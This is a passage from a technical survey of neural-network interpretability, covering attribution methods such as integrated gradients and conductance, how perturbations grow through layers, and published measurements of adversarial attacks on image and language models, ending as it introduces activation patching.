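| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | usually 20–300 backward passes |
| Occlusion with zero | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 run per part |
| Shapley-Shubik from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | a sample of n! orders |

### One score per pixel or token

A pixel has three colour values, a token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a feature map has many units. A readable map needs a single score per pixel or token, and the way researchers combine the numbers can change which part of the input seems to matter. Here are the gradients of two units with respect to three grey pixels:

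| Pixel | Gradients of the two units | Sum | Absolute sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.83 |
| B | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.12 |
| C | 3.5 and 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Pixel A ranks last by the sum, first by the absolute sum and second by the norm. The sum hides responses that cancel, but it needs only one backward pass for a whole layer, and integrated gradients still satisfies completeness when responses are summed. The absolute sum counts opposing responses but discards their signs, and it can't distinguish many weak responses from one strong one. The norm also discards signs, and it gives extra weight to strong responses. The norm has the clearest physical meaning, because a very small change in one pixel moves the layer's activations by a distance equal to the norm times the size of the change. None of the three measures shows which unit responded.

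Treating a feature map as a whole can also hide the response of interest. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) traced a feature map back to the earlier feature maps that drove it by searching for the smallest set that would preserve its activations. In one case, two irrelevant maps ranked above the relevant one because the target map was also responding strongly to other things in the image. To avoid this, they let the analyst select only the units over the region of interest, such as a panda's ear.

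### Bringing in the effect on the output

All of this concerns a unit's sensitivity to the input. Two methods from 2018 also take account of its influence on the output.

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) define a unit's internal influence as the derivative of the output with respect to the unit, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. The set can be a single image, all images of a class, or the points between a baseline and an input. This measures only the unit's effect on the output, so to relate the most influential units to pixels, they computed the gradients of those units with respect to the image. In VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, they used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible" as the output. The most influential feature map in a middle layer mostly responded to the top of the car, which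 is where the two classes differ.

Conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* introduced, multiplies the two responses inside one integral:

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h)·(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

where y is the network's output. Adding up Cᵢ over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance, and the totals of all units in a layer add up to the change in y from the baseline.

Suppose the small unit feeds into an output y = min(h, 0.5), which stops rising once h reaches 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 0.5, but ∂y/∂h is zero, so the unit's gradient times its activation is also zero. On the path from (0, 0), the unit and the output rise together only between α = 2/3 and α = 5/6, which gives conductances of 0.33 for x1 and 0.17 for x2, a total of 0.5. Internal influence averaged over the same path is 0.83 because it also includes the first two-thirds of the path, where the unit is zero.

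*How Important Is a Neuron?* objects that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If h = −x and y = h, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, yet the internal influence of h is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different quantities, and that nobody has shown why influences should add up to the change in output. They are right on this point, because +1 is the effect on y of raising h by 1, while −1 is what h contributed to the change in y between the baseline and the input. A researcher looking for a unit to edit may well want the influence.

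The experiments favour conductance as a record of contributions. For 100 photographs and 100 film-review sentences, the researchers switched off filters (the kernels that produce feature maps) one at a time and correlated the drop in the score with each measure:

| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
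| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient times activation does best on this test partly because switching off one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. When each method picked five filters for a simple classifier to recognise image classes from, conductance led 69% to 57% in accuracy. With 20 filters, it led 88% to 84%. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the image classifier's prediction.

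These tests check only how well a method ranks units. The evidence on how well it divides a unit's response among the inputs is more anecdotal. In the sentiment classifier, three filters had high conductance for the words "not good". Across about 4,000 other sentences, the same filters picked out softened praise and negations, with some stray errors.

The original formula for conductance was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a unit's total conductance equals the sum, over the steps of the path, of ∂y/∂h times the change in h since the previous step. This requires only one backward pass per step for all the units in a layer. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also derives integrated gradients for an intermediate layer, as an integral along a curve. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024)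 applied the faster formula to a transformer that ranks search results. The faster formula gives only each unit's total, so dividing that total among pixels or words still requires the original. For that purpose, Lundstrom and colleagues proposed an efficient way to score how much each hidden unit contributes to a chosen region of an integrated-gradients map.

Integrating gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input may not be worth the extra computation. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the units in a digit classifier to their baseline activations and compared the actual change in output with the change each method predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 256 for integrated gradients and 255 for a single gradient times the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT, which passes finite differences back through the network, had an error of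 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for integrated gradients. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the single gradient may not do as well elsewhere, because it fails when units are saturated.

### How tokens mix in a transformer

In a transformer, each layer holds one vector per token, and attention mixes in information from other positions. After a few layers, the vector at a word's position may depend on the whole text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this with what they call hidden token attribution. For the vector eⱼ at position j of some layer, the contribution of the input embedding xᵢ is

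cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

The shares for each vector add up to 1. The method uses a norm, which discards signs, because the aim is to measure how much of each token goes into the vector, not whether it helps or hurts a decision. Computing the exact derivatives takes one backward pass per number in the vector, as with any full Jacobian.

They applied it to BERT-Base, a 12-layer model from 2018 whose vectors have 768 numbers, on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. After the first layer, a vector's own input token made a median contribution of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the last layer. An equal split would give each token 1.7%, so a vector's own token still contributed much more than the average neighbour. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but another token contributed more for 18% of vectors by layer 6 and for 30% in the last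 two layers.

Most of the rest came from nearby words. The closest neighbours contributed the most at every depth Brunner and colleagues compared, although the contribution from tokens more than ten positions away grew in the later layers. One exception was the special token at the start of the text, whose vector BERT uses for classification. Contributions to it came mainly from the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences of each example, probably because BERT's training included judging whether one sentence follows another.

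A word with a small share can still be recoverable from the layer. Brunner and colleagues learned a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input embeddings and could pick out the right token in the sentence 93% of the time. The shares also depend on the choice of norm, so the "strong mixing" is partly a result of how the contributions are added up. Squaring the norms before dividing would give each token's share of the expected squared displacement under random noise. For a token with the median final share in a 58-token text, this could raise the share from 10.7% to as much as 45%, because squaring shrinks the many small contributions.

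Attention weights take much less computation to obtain than derivatives, but different weights can produce the same output, a problem that derivatives avoid. An attention head outputs a weighted average of one vector per token, and in BERT-Base those vectors span at most 64 dimensions. For a text of 128 tokens, there are therefore at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. Attention rollout, which multiplies weights across layers, starts from the same ambiguous weights.

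BERT's percentages don't apply to current chat models, which process text from left to right, so a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The full derivatives also take more computation now because the vectors are longer. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes avoids most of that computation, but its result covers only one chosen direction, while hidden token attribution covers the whole vector.

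### Removing what an attribution highlights

The most direct test of an attribution map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the network's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because the score may drop simply because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. One answer is to retrain the network on the altered images. If it still classifies them well, the deleted pixels weren't essential.

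Khakzar and colleagues applied this test to their own method, which simplifies the network for one image at a time. It scores every unit by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, removes the lowest-scoring units, and takes the gradient of the remaining network. This needs only two backward passes. In ResNet-50, they could remove about 70% of units while changing the output by 15% on average. The intermediate-layer version takes the derivative of the pruned network's output with respect to a layer's activations, sums the absolute values across channels, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. It therefore measures the layer's influence and assigns it to pixels by position, which is only a rough guide in deep layers, where a unit usually responds to a much wider area than the patch beneath it.

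They used the rankings of eight methods to choose between 10% and 90% of the pixels in small photographs and bird pictures, replaced those pixels with a constant, and retrained the network three times for each setting. When they replaced the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients, the main object stayed visible and retrained networks could still recognise it. Completeness did not help integrated gradients here. The intermediate-layer version did best, ahead of the pixel-level version and Grad-CAM, which also enlarges a coarse map from a late layer.

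Khakzar and colleagues suspect that smoothness explains part of this result, because a blob covers an object completely while a grainy map leaves parts of it visible. Retraining also produces a different network, so the test shows which pixels carry information about the class, and only indirectly what the original network used.

### Masks over pixels and channels

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce a chosen response, rather than scoring parts separately. The response can be a class score or a hidden activation. The method fixes an area, such as 10% of the image, and looks for the mask of that size that maximises the response when everything outside it is blurred. It repeats the search for several areas. The smallest mask whose response reaches a target,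 usually the response to the whole image, is called the extremal perturbation. The masks have to be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to find patterns that work like adversarial examples. With 1,600 optimisation steps for each of six areas, one image takes 9,600 forward and backward passes.

The same search works on channels. The mask has one number per channel, which multiplies that channel's activations at the split point, and the back part of the network computes the class score from the result. In a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, 25 were enough to restore the full score for one image. To see what those channels responded to, Fong and colleagues synthesised an image that strongly activated them. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find channels specific to that class.

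Such a set of channels is sufficient but may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier and found two almost equally good sets of feature maps for the same picture of a deer, each using different maps to detect the deer's head. A channel outside the mask may therefore duplicate one inside it. Channels also have no spatial order along which to smooth a mask, so the channel search lacks the protection against adversarial solutions that smoothing gives the pixel search.

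Fong and colleagues' formal comparison covers only pixel masks. It checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the object a person has outlined. On one dataset, their masks scored 88.0% with VGG16, compared with 76.3% for the plain gradient and 69.6% for always choosing the centre of the picture. On another, Grad-CAM scored 54.2% and their masks 51.5%. If a network relies on the background, even a perfectly accurate map would fail this test.

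### Baselines, noise and maps that ignore the weights

Critics of integrated gradients usually object that the baseline is arbitrary. The small unit is off at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so all three seem reasonable baselines for the input (1, 1), but they give x1 scores of 0.67, 0 and 1 respectively. In photographs, a black baseline assigns zero to every black pixel, including those that make up a blackbird. Researchers have responded by averaging over black and white baselines, or over many training images. This makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it is then harder to say what the input is being compared with. For a hidden unit, it helps to check the activation at the baseline first, because a unit that detects darkness, for example, will be highly active on a black image, and its scores will then account for a fall in activation.

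Gradients in deep networks also fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs, which makes the maps grainy. Averaging over noisy copies of the image helps, as does integrating along a path that avoids the noisiest regions. But Lundstrom and colleagues showed that integrated gradients can be oversensitive to the input for a common class of functions. For example, for a max-pooling unit max(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 0 and 1.01 at (1, 1.01), and 1.01 and 0 at (1.01, 1). The unit's activation is the same at both points, but the whole attribution has moved from one pixel to the other.

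Some maps of how parts of an input affect a unit barely depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through each unit and produces crisp outlines of objects. When Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained ResNet-50 with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, guided backpropagation's maps stayed much the same, while maps from plain gradients changed the most. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be reliable, since plain gradients did badly when the researchers deleted pixels and retrained the network.

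The weight-randomisation check needs adapting for a hidden unit. The unit's activation doesn't depend on later layers, so a map of its response should stay exactly the same when only those layers change. The check should instead randomise the weights in the layers up to the unit. If the map still doesn't change, it reflects the input image rather than the unit.

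## How a change grows or shrinks from layer to layer

To find where in a network a small change becomes a large one, researchers change the input and measure how much each layer's activations change. Attribution works in the opposite direction, from a hidden unit back to the input. For networks with random weights, theorists can calculate how fast a change should grow. These calculations help researchers know what to expect before measuring a trained network, since every trained network starts with random weights.

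### Random ReLU networks

Suppose every layer has n units and no biases, where n is large, and each weight is random, with mean 0 and variance s/n. Suppose also that a perturbation displaces one layer by a small distance D. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the n changes by its weights and adds up the products, so the change in its sum has variance (s/n)·D². The squares of these changes add up to s·D² over the n units. But a ReLU passes on a small change only when its input is positive, which is the case for about half of the units in a random network. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared displacement by s/2.

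With s = 2.5, the squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.25 per layer, so after 20 layers the displacement is about 9.3 times as long. The activations grow by the same factor, because the same calculation applies to them, so the relative displacement is no larger after 20 layers than at the start. With s = 2, the usual choice for ReLU networks, neither the displacement nor the activations grow.

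This holds for very small perturbations. A larger one switches some units on or off, and the activations of the two runs move closer together relative to their size. For example, two perpendicular inputs of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0. The similarity rises to 0.32 after one wide random ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, so the relative displacement falls from 1.41 to 1.17 and then 1.01.

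Many researchers had believed that displacements in ReLU networks grow exponentially with depth. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that at s = 2 they do not. They fed a curve of inputs through a random network and asked how long the resulting curve of outputs would be. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, the expected length changes by a factor of roughly

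exp(−(5/8)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. With 20 hidden layers of 100 units each, the curve shrinks by about 12%. Simulations with 500 random initialisations per architecture closely matched the theory.

Part of the confusion came from a typo in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017), which left a factor of 2 out of a theorem. As printed, the theorem implied that at s = 2 a curve becomes about 1.4 times as long at every layer of a wide network, or roughly 1,000 times as long after 20 layers.

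Per-layer bounds would be even further off. In a wide square layer with s = 2, the largest singular value of the weight matrix is about 2.83, and the product over 20 such layers is about a billion. Hanin and colleagues attribute the gap to the same mismatch between successive layers that made the bound too high in the two-input network, because nothing aligns the layers' strongest directions when the weights are random.

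### Order and chaos in tanh networks

A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so the activations can't keep growing along with the displacement. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through wide random tanh networks. The size of the activations settled quickly, often within four layers. From then on, each layer multiplied the squared length of a small displacement by about the same factor,

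χ = s · (the average of tanh′(h)² over the units),

where h is the sum a unit receives and tanh′(h) is the slope of the tanh function there. The slope is 1 at zero and approaches 0 for large sums, so larger weights raise s but also push more units onto the flat part of the curve.

Nearby inputs become more and more alike when χ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and move apart when χ is above 1 (the chaotic regime). Without biases, the boundary lies at s = 1. Over 20 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks a small displacement to 35% of its length and χ = 1.1 stretches it to 2.6 times its length. Because the activations stay the same size, the relative displacement changes by the same factor, unlike in a ReLU network. The growth in the chaotic regime eventually stops, typically after about 20 layers, when the correlation between the two runs reaches a fixed value. With very large weights that value is zero,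 so even two nearly identical inputs end up with uncorrelated activations.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected this to training. In the ordered regime, the difference between two inputs fades over a characteristic depth of −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and grows without limit as χ approaches 1. The same χ determines how gradients change as they pass backwards through the layers during training, so they vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. They trained fully connected networks of many depths on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and succeeded only when the network was not much deeper than the characteristic depth. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the exact boundary between the regimes because two copies of the same input then produce different activations.

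The usual s = 2 for ReLU networks also lies on the boundary, because it makes the growth factor s/2 equal to 1. A sensibly initialised network therefore starts training with little growth or shrinkage, and any strong amplification in the trained model must come from training or from the architecture.

### Growth over the remaining depth

Raghu and colleagues argued that a disturbance at any layer, not just at the input, should grow exponentially with the "remaining depth", the number of layers after it, so early disturbances should do the most damage. They tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise of magnitude 0.25 cut accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by barely 2 when added to the fifth.

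The result fits the prediction but is weak evidence that displacements grow. The noise was in the weights, and the same amount of noise can displace one layer much more than another, depending on the size of the layer's weights and inputs. The drop in accuracy also reflects the layer's influence, and nobody measured the displacements in the layers in between.

They also measured this growth more directly, by tracking a CIFAR-10 network during training. The network started at s = 2 and at first showed no exponential growth. As training enlarged the weights, a curve between two input pictures began to lengthen exponentially as it passed through the layers, except at the pooling layers and the final fully connected layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance, reduced this growth. But in a ReLU network, larger weights increase the magnitude of the activations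 as well as the length of the curve, so a longer curve does not by itself mean that the relative displacement rose.

### Attacks that need no amplification

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that an adversarial attack on a random network can succeed even if the layers don't magnify a tiny change until it overwhelms the signal. The paper starts with a single linear unit with d inputs and weights w that point in a random direction, so w·x is usually only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d. Moving x a distance of ‖x‖/√d along w, in the direction that shrinks the output, is then enough to bring the output to zero, and moving it slightly further reverses the sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is 1.8% of the image's length.

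Bartlett and colleagues showed that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are close enough to linear around a given input for the same argument to work, with constants that depend on the depth. The overall scale of the weights makes no difference, because it multiplies the output and its gradient equally. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, the output becomes almost constant, so an attacker can't flip it. Bartlett and colleagues left open how the sensitivity falls between these two extremes.

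They also bounded how far a small perturbation can move each hidden layer. Each layer's bound depends on the narrowest layer before it, since everything it receives has to pass through that narrowest layer.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to random convolutional networks. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the output, and for typical inputs the step's length is again of the order of ‖x‖/√d. The main part of the proof shows that a random convolutional layer is very unlikely to stretch any input direction by more than a fixed factor, however large the image. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how the number of channels changes between them, and a smooth activation function. The last condition excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the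 result to hold for ReLU too.

These theorems cover only random weights, but they show that a successful attack is not by itself evidence that a layer amplifies changes. Researchers therefore have to measure amplification separately.

### Measuring displacement in a trained network

The measurement is simple: one records every layer's activations in the clean run and in the perturbed run and compares them. The choice of measure matters more than it might seem. Suppose a layer's activations in the clean run are (3, 4):

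| Activations in the perturbed run | Displacement | Relative displacement | Cosine divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (8, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |

Cosine divergence is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. It doesn't depend on their overall size, so it is zero when (3, 4) becomes (6, 8). Displacement and relative displacement are the same whether (3, 4) becomes (6, 8) or (8, 4), though only (8, 4) changes the ratio between the two units' activations.

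Plain displacement is a poor way to compare layers, because it depends on each layer's scale and number of units. Relative displacement corrects for scale, but it can be misleading when all inputs share a large constant component. If we add 100 to both activations in every run, the displacements stay the same, but the relative displacement in the last row falls from 1 to about 0.03 and the cosine divergence falls almost to zero.

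Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by dividing the displacement by the average distance between the clean activations of different images. A value of 1 means the attack moved an image's activations by that average distance. A constant shared by all the activations cancels out of both distances.

CKA compares the activations of a whole set of inputs at once, and it misses different kinds of change. It first subtracts the mean of each run, so if an attack moves every image's activations by the same vector, CKA stays at 1, its value for identical activations. It also ignores rotations and uniform scaling. A displacement can therefore be large enough to change every prediction without lowering CKA. None of these measures accounts for the layer's influence on the output.

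### Random noise as a control

Any perturbation changes the layers' activations somewhat, so testing whether an attack has an unusual effect requires comparing it with random noise of equal size. If both grow at the same rate from layer to layer, the layers amplify changes in general. If only the attack grows, it lies in directions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

"Equal size" again depends on the norm. If an attack changes every colour value by exactly 8/255, random noise that changes each value by the same amount but with a random sign matches the attack in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 approximately matches the L2 norm, but some of its values will exceed the L-infinity budget. It makes sense to average over several random draws, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless.

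### Deviations in image classifiers

The idea that trained networks amplify attacks owes much to Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They tried to protect Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by removing the attack from the image before classifying it. Their results for a budget of 4/255 were odd:

| Treatment of the attacked images | Average distance from the clean image, per value | Accuracy |
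|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| Simple denoiser | 0.0359 | 51.4% |
| Denoiser with a U-net design | 0.0140 | 20.0% |

The simple denoiser doubled the distance from the clean image but helped far more than the U-net. Liao and colleagues attributed this to an "error amplification effect", in which the classifier's top layers magnify the small perturbation that a denoiser leaves behind. So they trained the U-net to reduce the displacement near the classifier's output instead of the difference in pixels, and the new version won a 2017 competition for defences. The table by itself shows only that the kind of perturbation matters more than its size. A small remaining perturbation can still fool the classifier if it points in a harmful direction. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the accuracies don't show how well the denoisers would work against an attacker who knew about them.

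*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly reported that perturbations gradually increased through the network, and that feature maps under attack showed activity in regions with no relevant content. The paper also warned that the amount of such noise is hard to compare between models with different architectures or training methods.

Steinberg and Munro measured the growth at ten points in a ResNet-18 that classified 92.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and it succeeded on 83.2% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The basic iterative method takes ten smaller steps and succeeded on 99.7%. Both had a perturbation budget of 3/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that works, and it succeeded on 100%.

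The average deviation mostly rose with depth, as Steinberg and Munro had expected. It fell only at the last linear layer, which turned 512 numbers into ten class scores. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the hidden layers' activations least, although it fooled the network every time, so the size of that change is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds.

The upward trend calls for some caution. Steinberg and Munro included only successful attacks, and at their last measuring point they recorded only which class the network chose. The deviation there therefore had to be the same for every image, and the curves had to end high whatever happened in earlier layers. They also did not test random noise as a control, and it might have produced a similar rise up to the final layers.

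Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, tested whether a layer keeps an attacked image close to its original. They used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours tend to stay close. A clean image and its attacked version count as overlapping if the attacked version is closer to the clean image on the map than any clean image of another class is. The layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap.

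They applied this to two undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, a 28-layer wide residual network and DENSER, a smaller network designed by an evolutionary search. In both, nearly all pairs overlapped in the early layers. In the wide network, the score fell to almost zero in the last of three groups of residual blocks, after the second block with an L2 budget of 0.5 and after the first with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In DENSER, most pairs overlapped until later in the network. Under the L-infinity attack, though, its score dropped sharply at an early convolution, recovered to nearly 1 a few layers later and then fell to zero.

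The recovery suggests that a deviation at one layer need not persist, but it could also be an artefact of the map, since t-SNE distorts distances and each layer gets a new map. The study again had no noise control. Valentim and colleagues used one trained copy of each architecture, and when they retrained the models, they could not reproduce the results for the wide network. The layer at which the score collapses may therefore depend on how the network was trained.

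In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) attacked VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures and, as a control, compared each attack with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At every strength they tried, the attack changed the network's response more than the noise did. The changes were generally larger in deeper layers, and the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth blocks stood out.

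However, they compared Grad-CAM heatmaps rather than activations. These heatmaps use gradients to show where in the image a layer affects the classification. They made one for each layer and calculated the cosine similarity between the heatmaps of the clean and perturbed images. This mostly tracks changes in the layer's influence. An attack changes the predicted class, so it would probably change the heatmap even at a layer whose activations have hardly changed.

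Renkhoff and colleagues called a layer "compromised" if its heatmap changed more than the median change under noise. Noise itself therefore compromises a layer half of the time. For attacks, the figure ranged from about 40%, which is lower than for noise, to 80%. It didn't rise steadily with the strength of the attack, and attacks at a quarter, two times and four times the original strength gave similar results. The two layers they singled out are candidates for closer study, but the percentages are weak evidence of how vulnerable each layer is.

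### Large filters in the first two layers

Amplification can also be studied by inspecting the weights. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial budgets of up to 12/255. They recorded the largest absolute weight in each 3 by 3 kernel and found much larger values in the first two layers than in the rest. They concluded that these two layers are primarily responsible for carrying perturbations from input to output.

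Under an L-infinity budget, every input value can change by the full budget, so a kernel's response can change by up to the budget times the sum of its absolute weights. The response of a kernel with nine weights of 0.1 can therefore change by 0.9 times the budget, while that of a kernel with one weight of 0.2 and eight zeros can change by only 0.2 times the budget. The largest weight is the wrong measure here because it would make the second kernel seem twice as sensitive as the first.

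Early layers can also have large weights for a more ordinary reason, which is that their units add up fewer products. A unit in the first layer adds up 27, from a 3 by 3 patch in three colours, whereas a unit in a late layer with 512 input channels adds up 4,608. Initialisation with s = 2 compensates by giving the weights a typical size of 0.27 in the first layer and 0.02 in the late one. Weights that differ by a factor of 13 can therefore produce equal amplification. In a ResNet, batch normalisation then rescales the results anyway.

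Sridhar and colleagues had a second piece of evidence. They rounded the activations down to a coarse grid after one layer or block at a time, to remove small perturbations before they could spread. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 trained and attacked at 8/255:

| Rounding | Attack computed without the rounding | Attack that takes the rounding into account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.77% | 48.77% |
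| After the first layer | 51.00% | 48.74% |
| After the last block | 48.84% | 49.56% |

Rounding after the first layer helps by about two points if the attacker ignores it. The benefit disappears if the attacker accounts for it, and rounding after the last block then does slightly better. The benefit against the attack that ignores rounding shows that small early changes matter for that attack, but neither the rounding results nor the weights show that the first two layers amplify perturbations more than later ones.

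### Typos, shuffled words and chosen tokens

The smallest possible perturbation of a text replaces a whole character or token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of edit on 300 Wikipedia passages: replacing random characters, substituting adjacent keys to imitate typing errors, replacing random tokens, replacing random words, swapping words for synonyms, and shuffling the tokens within a window. It tested the four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small versions of Qwen2.5 (2024), all tiny by current standards.

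They measured the effect on the output in two ways. Output divergence is the share of the model's generated continuation that changes. Negative log-likelihood is the model's average surprise per token, and the clean value of 3.92 corresponds to a typical probability of 2% for the correct token. With 30% of the text perturbed, the smallest GPT-2 gave these averages:

| Perturbation | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
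|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Typing errors | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffling | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The two measures disagree about which edit is worst, partly because the log-likelihood formula averages over the perturbed text, including the inserted tokens. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary are unpredictable, so a high value partly reflects the inserted text rather than a damaged computation.

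Chan and colleagues calculated CKA between the clean and perturbed activations at each layer. They left out the five dimensions that varied most, since these can dominate the score. Similarity generally fell as the edits became more frequent. It was lowest for random characters and typing errors and stayed fairly high for shuffling.

This ranking has a serious confound, which Chan and colleagues point out. A typing error can split one token into three, which moves every later token two positions along. CKA compares the activations position by position, so it registers a large change even where the model has processed the later words in much the same way. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed, and shuffling still changes which tokens are in which positions within the window.

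They also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. For each token's activations, the method finds the two nearest neighbours and divides the distance to the farther one by the distance to the nearer one. In a space with many dimensions, the two distances are nearly equal. The estimate is 1 divided by the average logarithm of this ratio, so an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. At higher perturbation rates, random characters and typing errors lowered the dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it most. The measure doesn't depend on where the activations are, so a perturbation could move all of them a long way without changing it.

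The internal and external measures also ranked the model families differently for token replacement. Replacing 30% of tokens raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.86 more in Qwen2.5 than in GPT-2, but it changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2. Shuffling changed both measures more in GPT-2. The families split text into tokens differently, so their log-likelihoods are only roughly comparable.

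Chan and colleagues also looked at individual attention heads in GPT-2. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next. The more strongly a head behaved this way, the more its attention tended to spread out under every kind of edit, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. They then put each head's clean output into the perturbed run and measured how much of the damage this undid. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to restored the most. The correlation between copying and recovered log-likelihood was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. It stayed positive after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, though copying heads may still just be more influential in general.

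The study comes closest to a random-noise control when it compares HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, with random tokens placed in the same positions. At each position, HotFlip uses the gradient to list the 50 replacement tokens that should raise the negative log-likelihood most, tries them all, and keeps the one that raises it most, if any do. At a 30% rate, HotFlip raised the negative log-likelihood of the smallest GPT-2 to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the control. It also lowered CKA further and raised the intrinsic dimension more. In all six models, HotFlip damaged the output more than random tokens did, although the gap in output divergence at this rate was only 0.03 to 0.07.

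The control matches the number and position of the edits but not their size. HotFlip's replacement tokens may have embeddings further from the originals than random tokens do, and this larger change at the input could explain part of the larger change in the layers. A test for amplification would need to match the embedding distances too, or divide each layer's displacement by the displacement of the embeddings.

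Most of HotFlip's strength came from running the model on many replacements rather than from the gradient itself. When HotFlip tried only the token that the gradient ranked first, the negative log-likelihood reached 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it reached 11.65. This fits the earlier warning about derivatives with respect to token embeddings.

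## Exchanging activations between a clean and a perturbed run

Comparing a clean run with a perturbed run shows how far each layer's activations have moved, but not which part of that movement changes the output. Activation swapping, called activation patching in many papers, tests this directly.

### How a swap works

Suppose we want to know which units in a layer carry the effect of a perturbation η.

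1. Cut the network at that layer into a front part F and a back part B.
2. Run the front part on both inputs and save the activations, h = F(x) and h′ = F(x + η).
3. Replace some of the activations in h with their counterparts from h′.
4. Run the back part on the mixture and compare the output with the clean output B(h).

We can write step 3 with a mask m, which is 1 for the activations we replace and 0 for the others:

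mixture = (1 − m)·h + m·h′.

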